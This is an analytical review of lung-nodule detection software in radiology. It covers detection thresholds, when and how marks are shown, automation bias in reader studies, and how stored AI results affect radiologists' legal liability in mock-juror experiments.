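*Validation of a deep learning computer aided system* (Murchison, Ritchie and colleagues, 2022) plots a commercial CT program's sensitivity against its false marks per scan. The test used 273 scans from an Edinburgh hospital, with 269 actionable nodules. The program found 82.3% of the nodules at one false mark per scan, 89.0% at two and about 95% at seven. Its highest sensitivity was 95.9%, at 10.9 false marks per scan.

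A newer program does better, but its curve has the same shape. *False-Positive–Constrained Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Lung Nodule Detection* (Artal, Alore and Sinner, 2026) gives the developer's own figures from 1,009 CT scans with 1,303 nodules of at least 5 mm. The table applies the paper's percentages to 1,000 scans containing 200 actionable nodules.

| False marks per scan | Sensitivity | Nodules marked | Nodules left unmarked | False marks in 1,000 scans | False marks added per extra nodule |
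|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 174 | 26 | 500 | |
| 1 | 91.7% | 183 | 17 | 1,000 | About 50 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 190 | 10 | 2,000 | About 160 |
| 9.6 | 98.4% | 197 | 3 | 9,600 | About 1,100 |

In 1,000 scans, software set to allow two false marks per scan instead of one finds about six more nodules and makes 1,000 more false marks. At the stricter setting, 183 of the 1,183 marks (15%) are correct, compared with only about 0.6% of the marks that the looser setting adds.

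The radiologist will gain fewer than six nodules, because they will already have found some and will probably dismiss the marks on others. If the radiologist had missed all six and, like de Hoop's readers, accepted one useful mark in five, the lower threshold would add about one reported nodule per 1,000 scans.

Dismissing false marks probably takes little time by comparison. In an experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Study reveals radiologists' odd interactions with lung CAD*, readers took five to 12 seconds to accept a correct mark. If dismissing a false one takes as long, 1,000 false marks would take about 1.4 to 3.3 hours.

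The larger problem is that radiologists may stop taking the marks seriously. Murchison and colleagues ran their reader study at a low threshold, which produced about seven false marks per scan. One reader or the other rejected 36 marks that a majority of the expert panel confirmed as nodules. The researchers suggest that the readers may have got into the habit of rejecting marks because there were so many, although the readers may also have disagreed about what counts as a nodule. At this setting the software marked about 95% of the nodules, but the radiologists using it found 80.3%, according to the paper's abstract. Other parts of the paper give 90.3% and 93.5%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

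### Why a high threshold makes silence less safe

At the strictest setting in the table, the software leaves 26 of the 200 nodules unmarked, compared with 10 at the setting that produces two false marks per scan. A real nodule is therefore 2.6 times as likely to go unmarked at the strictest setting.

Stricter settings also leave many more scans without any marks. If false marks fell on scans at random, 61% of nodule-free scans would have no marks at the strictest setting, compared with 14% at two false marks per scan and almost none at 9.6. A radiologist using the strictest setting would see many unmarked scans and find that most were normal. That experience could lead the radiologist to trust the absence of marks at the setting where it is least reliable.

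### Will the published curve hold in another hospital?

A threshold that gives one false mark per scan in a developer's data may give many more elsewhere. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a test of two commercial programs on 102 routine CT scans with slices 5 mm thick. The programs made 5.28 to 7.97 false marks per scan and found 80.2% to 89.2% of the nodules and masses. Software with that many false marks would find at least 95% on Artal's curve. Both the programs and the scans differ, and Murchison and colleagues had excluded scans with slices thicker than 3 mm. A hospital can estimate how many marks to expect by running the software on a few hundred of its own past scans.

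Hospitals can also reduce false marks by setting a minimum nodule size. *Performance of computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in low-dose CT* reports on 400 scans from NELSON, a large European screening trial. Leaving out nodules smaller than 50 mm³ (about 4.6 mm across) cut false marks from 3.7 to 1.9 per scan. The trial's protocol did not require follow-up for nodules that small, so hiding them did little harm. On Artal's figures, raising the detection threshold instead to cut false marks from two per scan to one would lose six of 200 actionable nodules.

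Software for chest radiographs often checks for several kinds of abnormality, each with its own threshold, and errors accumulate across them. In *Doctor's Orders*, researchers adjusted a commercial program's thresholds for seven findings, choosing for each the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The software then got all seven findings right in only 78 of 477 patients, and 364 patients had at least one false positive. A threshold that seems acceptable for nodules alone may therefore leave the radiologist with many false findings overall.

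### Showing marks after the radiologist's own reading

In second-reader use, the radiologist searches the whole scan without help, records any findings, and only then turns on the marks and examines each one. Searching first guards against missing a nodule because the software didn't mark it. The radiologist can also see which marks point to something they hadn't recorded and give those the most attention.

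The main disadvantage is the extra time. In the experiment that AuntMinnie describes, three readers spent an average of 9.7 minutes per scan on their own search and another 3.9 minutes reviewing the marks. Their sensitivity for nodules of 3 mm or more rose from 53% to 69%, and their false positives rose from 1.15 to 1.45 per patient. These readers searched far more slowly than radiologists do in routine screening, but reviewing the marks still took more than a quarter of their total time.

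A busy radiologist may hurry through the software's marks or skip them, or may rush the first search because the software will check it. Radiologists who use the software as a second reader can also still withdraw their own correct findings, as readers in de Hoop's study sometimes did.

Some software avoids most of the extra work by comparing its results with the finished report and alerting the radiologist only when the two disagree. Ohlmann-Knafo, Ramanauskas and colleagues tested such a program with eight readers and 247 radiographs in *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022). Average sensitivity rose from 66% to 80%, while specificity fell from 76% to 66%. When another radiologist first removed the alerts that looked wrong, sensitivity was 78% and specificity 73%.

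Among 1,000 people of whom 10 have a nodule, the unfiltered alerts would add one or two detections and about 99 false alarms. With the extra radiologist, there would be about one more detection and 30 more false alarms. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, assumed that a reader would accept every alert, so these figures don't measure how the readers responded.

### Showing marks during the reading

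In concurrent use, the marks are on the screen from the start, and the radiologist examines them while searching the rest of the lung, so the scan needs only one pass. In *Computer aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*, six radiologists read 50 scans both ways and were significantly faster with concurrent marks. Barnes (2010), in *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read*, reports a similar time saving in a Japanese experiment, with about the same accuracy.

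Other studies found that concurrent reading, the faster method, missed more nodules. Diagnostic Imaging's *Lung computer aided detection makes further improvements* describes a German comparison in which one radiologist found 52% of the nodules with concurrent marks and 57% with second-reader marks, while the other found 69% and 74%. Researchers in Verona also found second-reader use more sensitive but significantly slower, according to AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader*.

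The lost sensitivity could come from automation bias. But second-reader use also gives the radiologist two looks at the scan and more time, which might improve sensitivity even if the marks were useless. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group of radiologists who read each scan twice without software.

Concurrent marks save time compared with second-reader use, but may save none compared with reading alone. In *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening*, Murphy reports a randomised trial of 911 people having a lung check-up. Radiologists took about 15 seconds longer per scan with AI assistance, which was not a significant difference, and recommended twice as many follow-up scans. Software can shorten the search, but it also finds more nodules for the radiologist to assess and report.

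### Showing marks only where the radiologist asks

With on-request use, the software hides all its marks at first. When the radiologist clicks on a suspicious place, the software shows its mark and score if it has a finding there, and otherwise shows nothing. Radiologists get a second opinion when they are unsure, without seeing false marks in places that don't worry them.

In *New methods for using computer-aided detection information* (2014), Schalekamp, van Ginneken and colleagues had six radiologists and six residents read 300 chest radiographs, 111 of which showed a single nodule. The nodules averaged 16 mm across. Each participant read the radiographs once without the software and once with its marks and scores available on request. The researchers also had a computer take a weighted average of the reader's score and the software's score at each place the reader had reported.

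| | Area under the curve | Partial area (specificity of 80% to 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Reader with marks on request | 0.834 (p = 0.15) | 0.128 |
| Automatic average of the two scores | 0.834 (p = 0.006) | 0.137 |

The partial area covers only the part of the curve with few false alarms, where a department would want to work. Dividing it by the width of that part, 0.2, gives the average sensitivity there, which is 64% both for readers alone and for readers with marks on request, and 68.5% for automatic averaging. On the full curve, marks on request and automatic averaging had the same average gain, but only the gain from automatic averaging was statistically significant, probably because it varied less between readers.

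Neither method could help with nodules that the readers had never noticed. The automatic average only changed scores at places they had reported, so its gain came entirely from scoring those places better. The software's scores therefore contained useful information that the readers failed to use when they could ask for it. An earlier conference abstract by the group, *Computer aided detection of lung nodules in chest radiographs* (Schalekamp, van Ginneken and colleagues, 2013), suggests that a lack of confidence in the software may explain this. That would fit the underweighting Agarwal and colleagues found, although the readers may just have asked too rarely.

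Automatic averaging is harder to use outside an experiment. Radiologists normally report in words, so they would have to score every suspicious place before the computer could combine the scores. Somebody would also have to decide what happens when a radiologist wants to report a finding but averaging puts its score below the limit.

The group also compared the software with a second human reader. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports that the researchers averaged the scores of every pair of readers, and averaged each reader's scores with the software's. They measured sensitivity over the same specificity range as above.

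| | Lowest sensitivity | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 45.5% | 64% | 78.2% |
| One reader and the software | 58.1% | 67.8% | 81.1% |
| Two readers | 58.3% | 73.1% | 83.8% |

The software by itself had an average sensitivity of 35% in this range, lower than the weakest reader's. It could still improve the average reader's performance because it made different mistakes. The best reader gained more from the software than from being paired with colleagues, but three of the 12 readers did worse when paired with it.

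In an earlier study of 20 CT scans, *Pulmonary nodules on multi-detector row CT scans*, readers found more nodules with software than with a second reader. Single readers found 50% of the nodules on average, pairs of readers found 63%, and a reader using software set to three false marks per scan found 76%. The result for radiographs therefore doesn't settle whether a hospital should prefer a second reader or software for CT, and both programs are now old.

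On-request marks have done better than ordinary marks in mammography. In an experiment by Hupse and colleagues, readers found 73 of 80 cancers with marks on request and 67 with ordinary marks, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. Health Imaging reports that, in the same experiment, the partial area under the curve rose from 0.57 without software to 0.62 with marks on request but did not improve with ordinary marks. The researchers thought that false marks in unexpected places had disrupted the reading. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* reports another experiment, in which reading took about 85 seconds per case with or without on-request marks.

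When software shows its marks only on request, the nodules that still get missed are typically ones the radiologist never looked at and so never clicked on. These search misses are a particular problem on CT, where radiologists leave much of the lung unsearched. On-request marks are better suited to radiographs, where search misses are a minority of missed nodules.

### Letting the software choose which scans to read

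In pre-screening, the software analyses every scan first, and radiologists read only those it flags. This is the only one of the four methods that can reduce the number of scans radiologists read, but also the only one that gives them no chance to find nodules on scans the software does not flag.

AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?* describes a comparison by Meesun Lee and colleagues (2025), who used CT scans from 366 people in a Korean screening trial. One of five radiologists read each scan, both with and without the software. From these readings, the researchers worked out what would have happened with the software in three roles. As an assistant, it helped with every scan. As a pre-screener, it selected the scans for the radiologist to read. As a backup, it sent a scan back for a second reading if it had put the scan in a higher risk category than the radiologist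 had.

| Use of the software | Mean reading time | Sensitivity | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 161 seconds | 64.8% | Radiologists read every scan |
| Pre-screener | 143 seconds | 62.9% | 15.3% of scans go unread |
| Backup | 225 seconds | 66.4% | Radiologists reread 38.8% of scans |

Reading without software took 164 seconds. The times and sensitivities come from Hall (2025), in *What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?* The sensitivities are for nodules that call for more than the usual yearly scan. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that pre-screening lowered the recall rate, the share of people called back, from 22.1% to 20.8%. Only pre-screening had a higher net benefit than reading without software.

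Net benefit puts cancers found and needless recalls on the same scale:

net benefit = (people with cancer recalled − w × people without cancer recalled) ÷ people screened.

The weight w expresses how bad a needless recall is compared with missing a cancer. It equals p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the lowest probability of cancer at which a doctor would recall someone. If p is 2%, w is 1/49, so 49 needless recalls cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

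Suppose radiologists working alone recall 221 of 1,000 people, including eight with cancer. If 49 unnecessary recalls count as much as one cancer found, the other 213 recalls count as much as 4.3 cancers, which leaves a net benefit of 3.7 per 1,000. If pre-screening recalls 208 people and also finds eight cancers, its net benefit is 3.9. When two methods find the same number of cancers, the one with fewer recalls has the higher net benefit, whatever weight unnecessary recalls are given. Lee and colleagues explain their result this way, since no arrangement identified additional patients with cancer and all except pre-screening increased recalls.

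But if pre-screening found seven cancers per 1,000 people instead of eight, its net benefit would fall to 2.9 and the ranking would reverse. A study of 366 people can't rule out a loss of that size. The study also had little chance of showing that the assistant or backup found extra cancers.

*Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review that draws on a larger body of evidence, estimates that AI assistance would find between 150 and 750 more cancers per million people screened. Assistance would also put between 59,700 and 79,600 more people without cancer under needless CT surveillance. Even the most favourable combination of these figures gives about 80 people under needless surveillance for each extra cancer found. Assistance would then have a net benefit only if finding one cancer were worth at least that much needless surveillance.

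### Scans that no person sees

European researchers have tested pre-screening on more people, and usually call it first-reader use. In *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study* (2025), Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues ran a commercial program on 1,252 scans from the British UKLS trial. The program cleared a scan if it found no nodule of at least 100 mm³ (about 5.8 mm across). It detected all 31 cancers in that screening round, but cleared one of the scans with cancer because the nodule was below that size. The researchers report that 99.8% of cleared scans had no cancer (the negative predictive value), and estimate that the program could reduce reading work by up to 79%.

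The negative predictive value of 99.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because only 2.5% of these people had cancer and clearing every scan unseen would have given 97.5%. The sensitivity of 30 out of 31 is more informative, but with so few cancers the true value could be as low as about 83%. The paper concludes that first-reader use "does not lead to missed lung cancers", but the program cleared one small cancer. Whether that patient would have been harmed depends on how soon the next scan took place.

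The software did less well against an expert panel, which judged whether a scan needed follow-up, regardless of any cancer diagnosis. Its negative predictive value was 92.0% by this measure. The panel considered 815 scans negative, so the software can have cleared at most about 886 scans, or 71% of the total. The 79% must therefore depend on another assumption, and a hospital should not plan its staffing around it.

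In one large comparison, radiologists missed more than the software did. *Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025) covers 3,678 first-round scans from a European screening trial, which led to 102 referrals for further tests. The software would have missed three of those referrals, and radiologists would have missed 12. In a smaller Swedish study, *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, the software missed or underrated 29 scans that needed follow-up, or 14%. None of the 29 showed a cancer that was treated during the study, and newer guidelines would have classed them all as negative. The software could have saved 49% of the reading work in that study.

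The estimated savings range from 15% to 79%, probably in large part because the programs and studies used different rules for clearing a scan. Radiologists also read the scans in all of these studies, so no patient's care depended on the software being right.

If no person looks at a scan, the patient also misses out on anything else a radiologist would have noticed. A chest CT shows the heart, the spine and part of the liver, and software that detects only lung nodules won't report an aneurysm or a tumour elsewhere. The hospital loses its check on the software too, because nobody can count the nodules it missed on scans that no radiologist read. A hospital that uses pre-screening could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, but cancers among them would be so rare that the sample would have to be large.

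A less drastic arrangement replaces one of two readers with software, so a person would still see every image. In Japan, where two people read each screening radiograph, *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three programs with the human first readers. The programs detected between 62.5% and 77.3% of the abnormalities, and the first readers detected 59.3%. However, the test cases came from examinations that the two human readers had already flagged, so the comparison leaves out lesions that both had missed. The second reader might also become less careful after seeing that the software had found nothing.

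### Matching the threshold to the timing

The right threshold depends on what happens after the software marks a place or leaves it unmarked. The following suggestions come from that reasoning, and none of the studies above tested them.

| When the output appears | Effect of an unmarked nodule | Effect of a false mark | Suitable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the radiologist's own reading | The radiologist has already searched for it | A second look at that place | Fairly high |
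| During the reading | The radiologist may search less carefully | A distraction from the start | Intermediate |
| On request | The radiologist may ask, see nothing and drop the finding | None, unless the radiologist asks about that place | Low |
| Before any radiologist reads the scan | Nobody looks for it | The radiologist reads a scan that would otherwise go unread | Low |

In pre-screening, a low threshold makes the software less likely to clear a scan that has a nodule, but it also leaves few scans to clear. If any mark sent a scan to a radiologist, and false marks fell at random at an average of two per scan, the software would clear only about 14% of the nodule-free scans. The British researchers estimated a much larger saving because their program ignored nodules below 100 mm³, but that rule also caused it to clear a scan with cancer.

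When radiologists used the software as a backup in Lee and colleagues' comparison, they had to reread 38.8% of the scans, which accounts for most of the extra minute per scan. The researchers simulated all three arrangements with the same software results, although each probably needs its own setting. A threshold high enough to send back only one scan in 20 would make backup use much faster and might keep some of the gain in sensitivity.

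## What the screen shows and what the record keeps

Two programs with the same threshold and timing can still lead a radiologist to different decisions. One may show only the word "abnormal", while the other draws a box around the suspected nodule and adds a score. The extra detail gives the radiologist more to check, but it can also make a wrong result more convincing. Hospitals also choose whether to keep the output on file. If they keep it, a mark that a radiologist dismissed could later become evidence in a lawsuit.

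### What each display lets a radiologist check

| Display | What the radiologist can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" or "abnormal" | Whether the software agrees about the image as a whole | The software may have reacted to a different spot |
| Box or circle | Whether there is a lesion at that place | A place without a box can seem safe |
| Score or confidence level | How strongly the result points to cancer, if the radiologist knows how often such results are right | It can look like a probability of cancer when it isn't one |
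| Heat map | Which parts of the image influenced the result most | It shows where the software reacted but not why |
| Written description | Whether the stated size, density and edge match the image | A correct description can accompany a wrong conclusion |
| Example images | Whether the nodule resembles the examples | Benign and malignant nodules can look alike |

A label with no location is the hardest kind of mark to check. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint spot in the left lung, and the software labels the radiograph "abnormal" because of a rib end on the right. The radiologist will probably take the label as support for the spot, although the software detected nothing there. A box around the rib end would have shown that the label referred to something else.

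### Labels and boxes on 90 radiographs

In the main experiment on labels and boxes, Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists at one American institution read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, at least a month apart. Half of the radiographs showed a lung cancer. The radiologists read them first without software and then with what they believed were three different AI programs.

One of the researchers, not a real program, had chosen the results, which were the same in all three sessions. They were right for 78 radiographs, wrongly "normal" for four with cancer and wrongly "abnormal" for eight without cancer. In two sessions the radiologists saw only the label. The experimenter told them that the study would save the results in one of these sessions and delete them in the other. In the last session the study would again save the results, and a box marked the suspicious area on every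 radiograph labelled "abnormal".

The radiologists decided for each radiograph whether to recommend a follow-up CT. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had doubted the cover story, and analysed the decisions of the other five. The table shows their errors on the 12 radiographs with planted mistakes.

| What the radiologists had | Cancers missed (4 wrongly "normal" radiographs) | False alarms (8 wrongly "abnormal" radiographs) |
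|---|---|---|
| No software | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label, results saved | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label, results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, results saved | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A wrong "normal" label made the radiologists miss cancers that they almost always found on their own. They missed fewer of these cancers in the session with boxes than in the one with saved labels (p = .04). But five radiologists read only four cancers each, for 20 readings per session, so the difference is only two or three readings.

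None of these four cancers ever had a box, so any benefit from boxes must have come from the way radiologists read radiographs without one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save effort on the marked radiographs and leave radiologists more attention for the rest. A box also lets a radiologist see when the program has marked a plainly harmless shadow, a mistake that a label alone would hide. Seeing such mistakes could make the radiologist more sceptical of the program's "normal" results.

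The order of the sessions could also explain the result. The session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every radiograph three times. They may have remembered some of the cases or become warier of software.

The better evidence for boxes comes from the 41 cancers that the software labelled correctly, ten times as many as there were among the planted errors. The radiologists recommended CT for more of these cancers when they had a box than when they had only a label (p < .001), although the order of the sessions is a problem here too.

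For false alarms, the difference between the label alone and the label with a box could be due to chance (p = .19). Even without software, the radiologists recommended CT for about half of these eight normal radiographs. The researchers had told them that all the images came from smokers aged 55 to 75, so they may have thought a CT worthwhile for any doubtful shadow. If so, a wrong "abnormal" label would often have confirmed a doubt they already had.

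Bernstein and colleagues think wrong results could do more harm in practice, because they put the errors on cases that radiologists were likely to read correctly. This is plausible for the four cancers but not for the eight normal radiographs, which the radiologists got wrong half the time. The radiologists also saw only frontal views and didn't have to point to the lesion, so a recommendation for CT counted as correct even if they had the wrong spot in mind.

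### Showing or hiding the boxes

The effect of a box depends heavily on the reader. In the eye-tracking pilot by Matsumoto and colleagues, the three radiologists spent an average of 4.9 seconds longer on correctly boxed radiographs when the boxes were visible, and their gaze covered an average of 10.5 percentage points more of the lung. Their results differed sharply on the 48 normal radiographs without a box. With the display on, one reader went from 31 correct readings to 47, while the other two went from 45 to 35 and from 46 to 42.

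The reader who improved on the normal radiographs was also the one who found far fewer of the unmarked nodules with the display on. With the display on, this reader's gaze typically travelled about 2,200 pixels on unmarked normal radiographs but about 4,000 on unmarked radiographs with a nodule. (The appendix appears to swap the labels of the two sessions, so these figures follow the main table.) The reader may have missed some nodules by noticing something in the image and then deciding not to report it, which would fit the longer path. This is only a possibility, because just eight of the radiographs with an unmarked nodule had usable gaze data.

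If other radiologists differ as much, no single default will suit a whole department, and a button that hides the boxes would let each radiologist choose. The pilot can't show which setting is best, because the boxes were simulated and all three radiologists read with them first.

### Scores and confidence levels

AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* warns that a score of 87 on a scale from 0 to 100 does not mean an 87% chance of malignancy. A program can rank nodules very well, with nearly all the malignant ones at the top, and still give scores far from the true probabilities.

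Confidence levels can be even harder to read. The program that Ewals and colleagues tested showed the confidence level for each "benign" or "malignant" label as a small bar graph, with the predictive value beside it. The table converts all six possible results into the chance of cancer.

| Class | Confidence | Chance that the nodule is malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | High | 38% |
| Malignant | Medium | 30% |
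| Malignant | Low | 25% |
| Benign | Low | 6% |
| Benign | Medium | 3% |
| Benign | High | Under 1% |

About six in ten nodules classed as "malignant, high confidence" are benign, but a radiologist could easily take the label to mean that cancer is nearly certain. A nodule classed as benign with low confidence has a 6% chance of being malignant, just above the 5% limit that Kim and colleagues used for their lowest-risk group, so the patient might still need follow-up.

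The radiologists said the predictive values were hard to interpret, and Ewals and colleagues suggest that bar graphs alone might work better. Bar graphs would be quicker to read but would remove the only warning that a high-confidence "malignant" result is usually wrong. A plain sentence might be safer, such as "of 100 nodules with this result, 38 were malignant". The hospital would have to take the figure from patients like its own. The figures in the table are approximate because the researchers calculated them for whole patients and then applied them to single nodules.

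### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's result. It looks like a box with soft edges. A radiologist can use it to see whether the software reacted to the nodule or to something irrelevant, such as a wire. According to AuntMinnieEurope's article on residents, a heat map can also make a wrong result more convincing.

In the best available test, which used mammograms, heat maps made radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment, which Filippo Pesapane led at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without software, then with a program's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heat map, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had moved 30% of the suggested categories up or down by one step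 without telling the radiologists.

| When the altered advice appeared | Error counted | Advice only | Advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | Followed the wrong advice | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first decision | Changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The heat maps helped the least experienced readers most. These readers followed 41.7% of the wrong advice without heat maps and 20.0% with them. The most experienced readers followed 30.0% without heat maps, and with them still made a biased decision in about one altered case in six.

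Such a large reduction would be valuable, but the experiment has two weaknesses. The radiologists always saw the heat maps last, and by then they may have learned that the program was often wrong. The altered advice may also have been easier to spot than a real mistake. If the heat maps still reflected the program's original analysis, a strongly coloured mass with an oddly low category could have revealed the alteration. When a program misses a cancer because it did not react to it, the heat map is blank there too and gives no such clue.

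The table also shows that radiologists who had already made a decision followed the wrong advice almost as often as those who saw the advice first. Reading the scan before seeing the output may help a radiologist search the whole image, but in this experiment it gave little protection against a wrong category.

### Descriptions of the nodule

Written descriptions seem well suited to lung nodules, since radiologists already judge them by size, density and edge. Ewals and colleagues tested such descriptions with 20 radiologists, three still in training, from seven Dutch hospitals. Each assessed seven CT scans, first alone and then with the software. Half of the radiologists saw only the marks, classes and confidence levels, while the other half also saw each nodule's diameter, density, edge and location.

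The descriptions had no significant effect on how often the radiologists changed their answers, but they lowered trust in the software. Trust fell significantly over the seven scans among the radiologists who saw descriptions (p = .02) and did not change significantly among the others. Some of those who saw descriptions had noticed that the software gave different malignancy predictions for nodules with the same listed features.

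The participants were right to be puzzled, because the descriptions had nothing to do with how the program reached its results. Two expert radiologists had written them by hand, but the participants believed the software had produced them. Ewals and colleagues accept that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the program could be inconsistent. The descriptions were therefore useful in one respect, because they gave the participants something to compare across nodules.

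Before the first scan, every radiologist went through a tutorial on what the program could do and where it tended to fail. Half of them answered four questions during it and received feedback. The average score on a test of how well they understood the software rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11. The tutorial with questions worked no better than the one without, but with ten people per group, only a large difference would have shown. Using the software on seven scans did not improve their understanding any further.

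The effect on decisions was modest. The radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of malignancy in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12. The number of assessments with correct follow-up advice rose from 94 to 100. But all seven patients had lung cancer, so the experiment could not show how often the software would lead to needless early scans in other patients.

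The radiologists' confidence changed far more than their decisions did. In 75 assessments, they became more confident about the nodules they had found. The software had found exactly the same nodules as the radiologist in only 26 assessments, so in at least 49 the radiologist became more confident after seeing output that differed from their own reading. The researchers suggest that an extra check makes radiologists feel safer whether or not they agree with it.

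### When a better explanation supports a wrong answer

A description might work better if the program used it to calculate its result. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that first scores features of a lung nodule, such as how round or spiky it is, and then calculates malignancy from those scores. The program can show the score for each feature and, for comparison, images of other nodules typical of that feature.

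Six radiologists judged 36 nodules. For a third of the nodules, they saw only the malignancy prediction. For another third they also saw the feature scores, and for the rest they saw the scores and the example images. The researchers chose the cases so that half the predictions were wrong.

The radiologists did best with the fullest explanation when the prediction was right, but worst with it when the prediction was wrong. The scores alone made little difference when the prediction was wrong. The radiologists' confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as the program gave more explanation. Most still found the feature scores helpful, and some said the scores and examples reminded them which features to check.

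This result directly concerns lung nodules, but it is weak evidence. Each type of display had only six wrong predictions, and these were on different nodules, so one display may have had harder cases. The radiologists also saw a single slice instead of a scan they could scroll through, and they knew nothing about the patient. With so little information, they may have relied on the program more than they would at work.

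A truthful explanation could mislead a radiologist. Suppose the program correctly describes a nodule as round, sharp-edged and solid, but wrongly concludes that it is benign. The radiologist checks the description, finds it correct, and becomes more willing to accept the conclusion. But checking the description doesn't test the conclusion, because some cancers are also round and sharp-edged. The radiologist still has to ask how often nodules with those features are malignant.

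A larger American experiment compared two ways of presenting a program's advice on chest radiographs. It included 220 physicians, most of them still in training, and 132 were radiologists. Each read eight radiographs with advice from a simulated program, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area the advice was based on, and the others saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis.

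| Program's advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians did significantly better with boxes when the advice was right. They did slightly worse with boxes when it was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. They also spent about four seconds less on advice that came with a box, and agreed with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. Boxes seem to make advice easier to accept as well as easier to check.

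In one case, the patient had a broken rib and the wrong advice was that the radiograph showed a lung nodule. Only 8 of the 58 physicians given this advice diagnosed the fracture, compared with 87 of the 161 given the correct advice. No physician recorded a diagnosis without advice, so the experiment can't show how many would have recognised the fracture on their own.

### Does a stored result change the reading?

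Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether radiologists behave differently when they believe that the output will stay on file. With labels only, the false-alarm rate on the eight radiographs wrongly labelled "abnormal" was 86.0% when radiologists thought the results would be saved and 80.5% when they thought they would be deleted (p = .03). The miss rates on the four radiographs wrongly labelled "normal" were 33.0% and 26.7%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .13).

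The researchers conclude that radiologists are less willing to contradict the software if there is a record of the disagreement. The order of the sessions is less of a problem here, because three radiologists had the saved results first and two had the deleted ones first. But 5.5 percentage points of 40 readings is only about two readings, so the conclusion depends heavily on the statistical model. The radiologists also knew that no patient could sue them, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of real legal risk, which might be larger.

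### What mock jurors think of a dismissed mark

Radiologists have some reason to worry about such records. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment by Grayson Baird, Bernstein and colleagues in which members of the public acted as jurors. About 680 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing a lung cancer, and about 650 read about one being sued for missing a brain bleed. Each person read one of five versions, which differed only in what they disclosed about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) adds that the patient in the lung cancer case died after the delay in treatment.

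The table shows how many participants sided with the patient or the patient's family.

| What the participants read about the software | Lung cancer | Brain bleed |
|---|---|---|
| No software involved | 65.2% | 56.3% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 56.4% | 34.0% |
| It found the abnormality | 78.7% | 72.9% |
| It found it, and 50% of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 73.1% | 48.8% |

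For lung cancer, the share of people who sided against the radiologist was 13.5 percentage points higher when the software had found the cancer than when no software was used. When the software had also missed the cancer, the share was almost the same as without software. On these figures, dismissing a correct mark increases a radiologist's legal risk, but relying on the absence of a mark does not.

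Disclosing the software's error rate clearly helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. In the lung-cancer case it lowered the share by only 6 or 7 points. With about 136 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The error rates could mislead a jury. In a screening group where 1% of people have cancer, a program that called every scan normal would also be wrong in 1% of its "normal" results. That rate sounds impressive, but jurors can't judge it unless they also know how common the disease is. The 50% rate of false flags is lower than that of most detection software. In the example of 1,000 people with 10 cancers, 92% of the flags were false, and jurors who heard such a figure might be more forgiving of a radiologist who dismissed one.

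### How fear of a lawsuit could change overrides

A radiologist who wants to avoid blame has a reason to accept more marks. The size of this effect is uncertain, but the jurors' answers allow a rough calculation. If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 needless CT scans, a scan is worthwhile when the probability of cancer is above about 5%. Jurors sided against the radiologist about a fifth more often when the software had found the cancer. If the radiologist therefore treated a miss as equal to 24 needless scans, that threshold would fall to 4%. About 3% of the marks that de Hoop's readers dismissed were on cancers, so this change alone would not justify accepting all of them.

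The legal pressure on radiologists could be greater than the study suggests, because its participants judged a case that had already reached court, and a stored mark might also make a patient more likely to sue. Fear of being sued could lead radiologists to reject fewer useful marks, but it would not help them tell useful marks from false ones. They would find some more cancers and send many more healthy people for scans.

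A later experiment suggests that the way the radiologist worked also matters to jurors. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the software had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, according to AJMC (2026), the radiologist read it first without the software and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Jurors sided with the patient significantly more often after the single reading. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that two readings take longer but reduce the legal risk, and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower risk.

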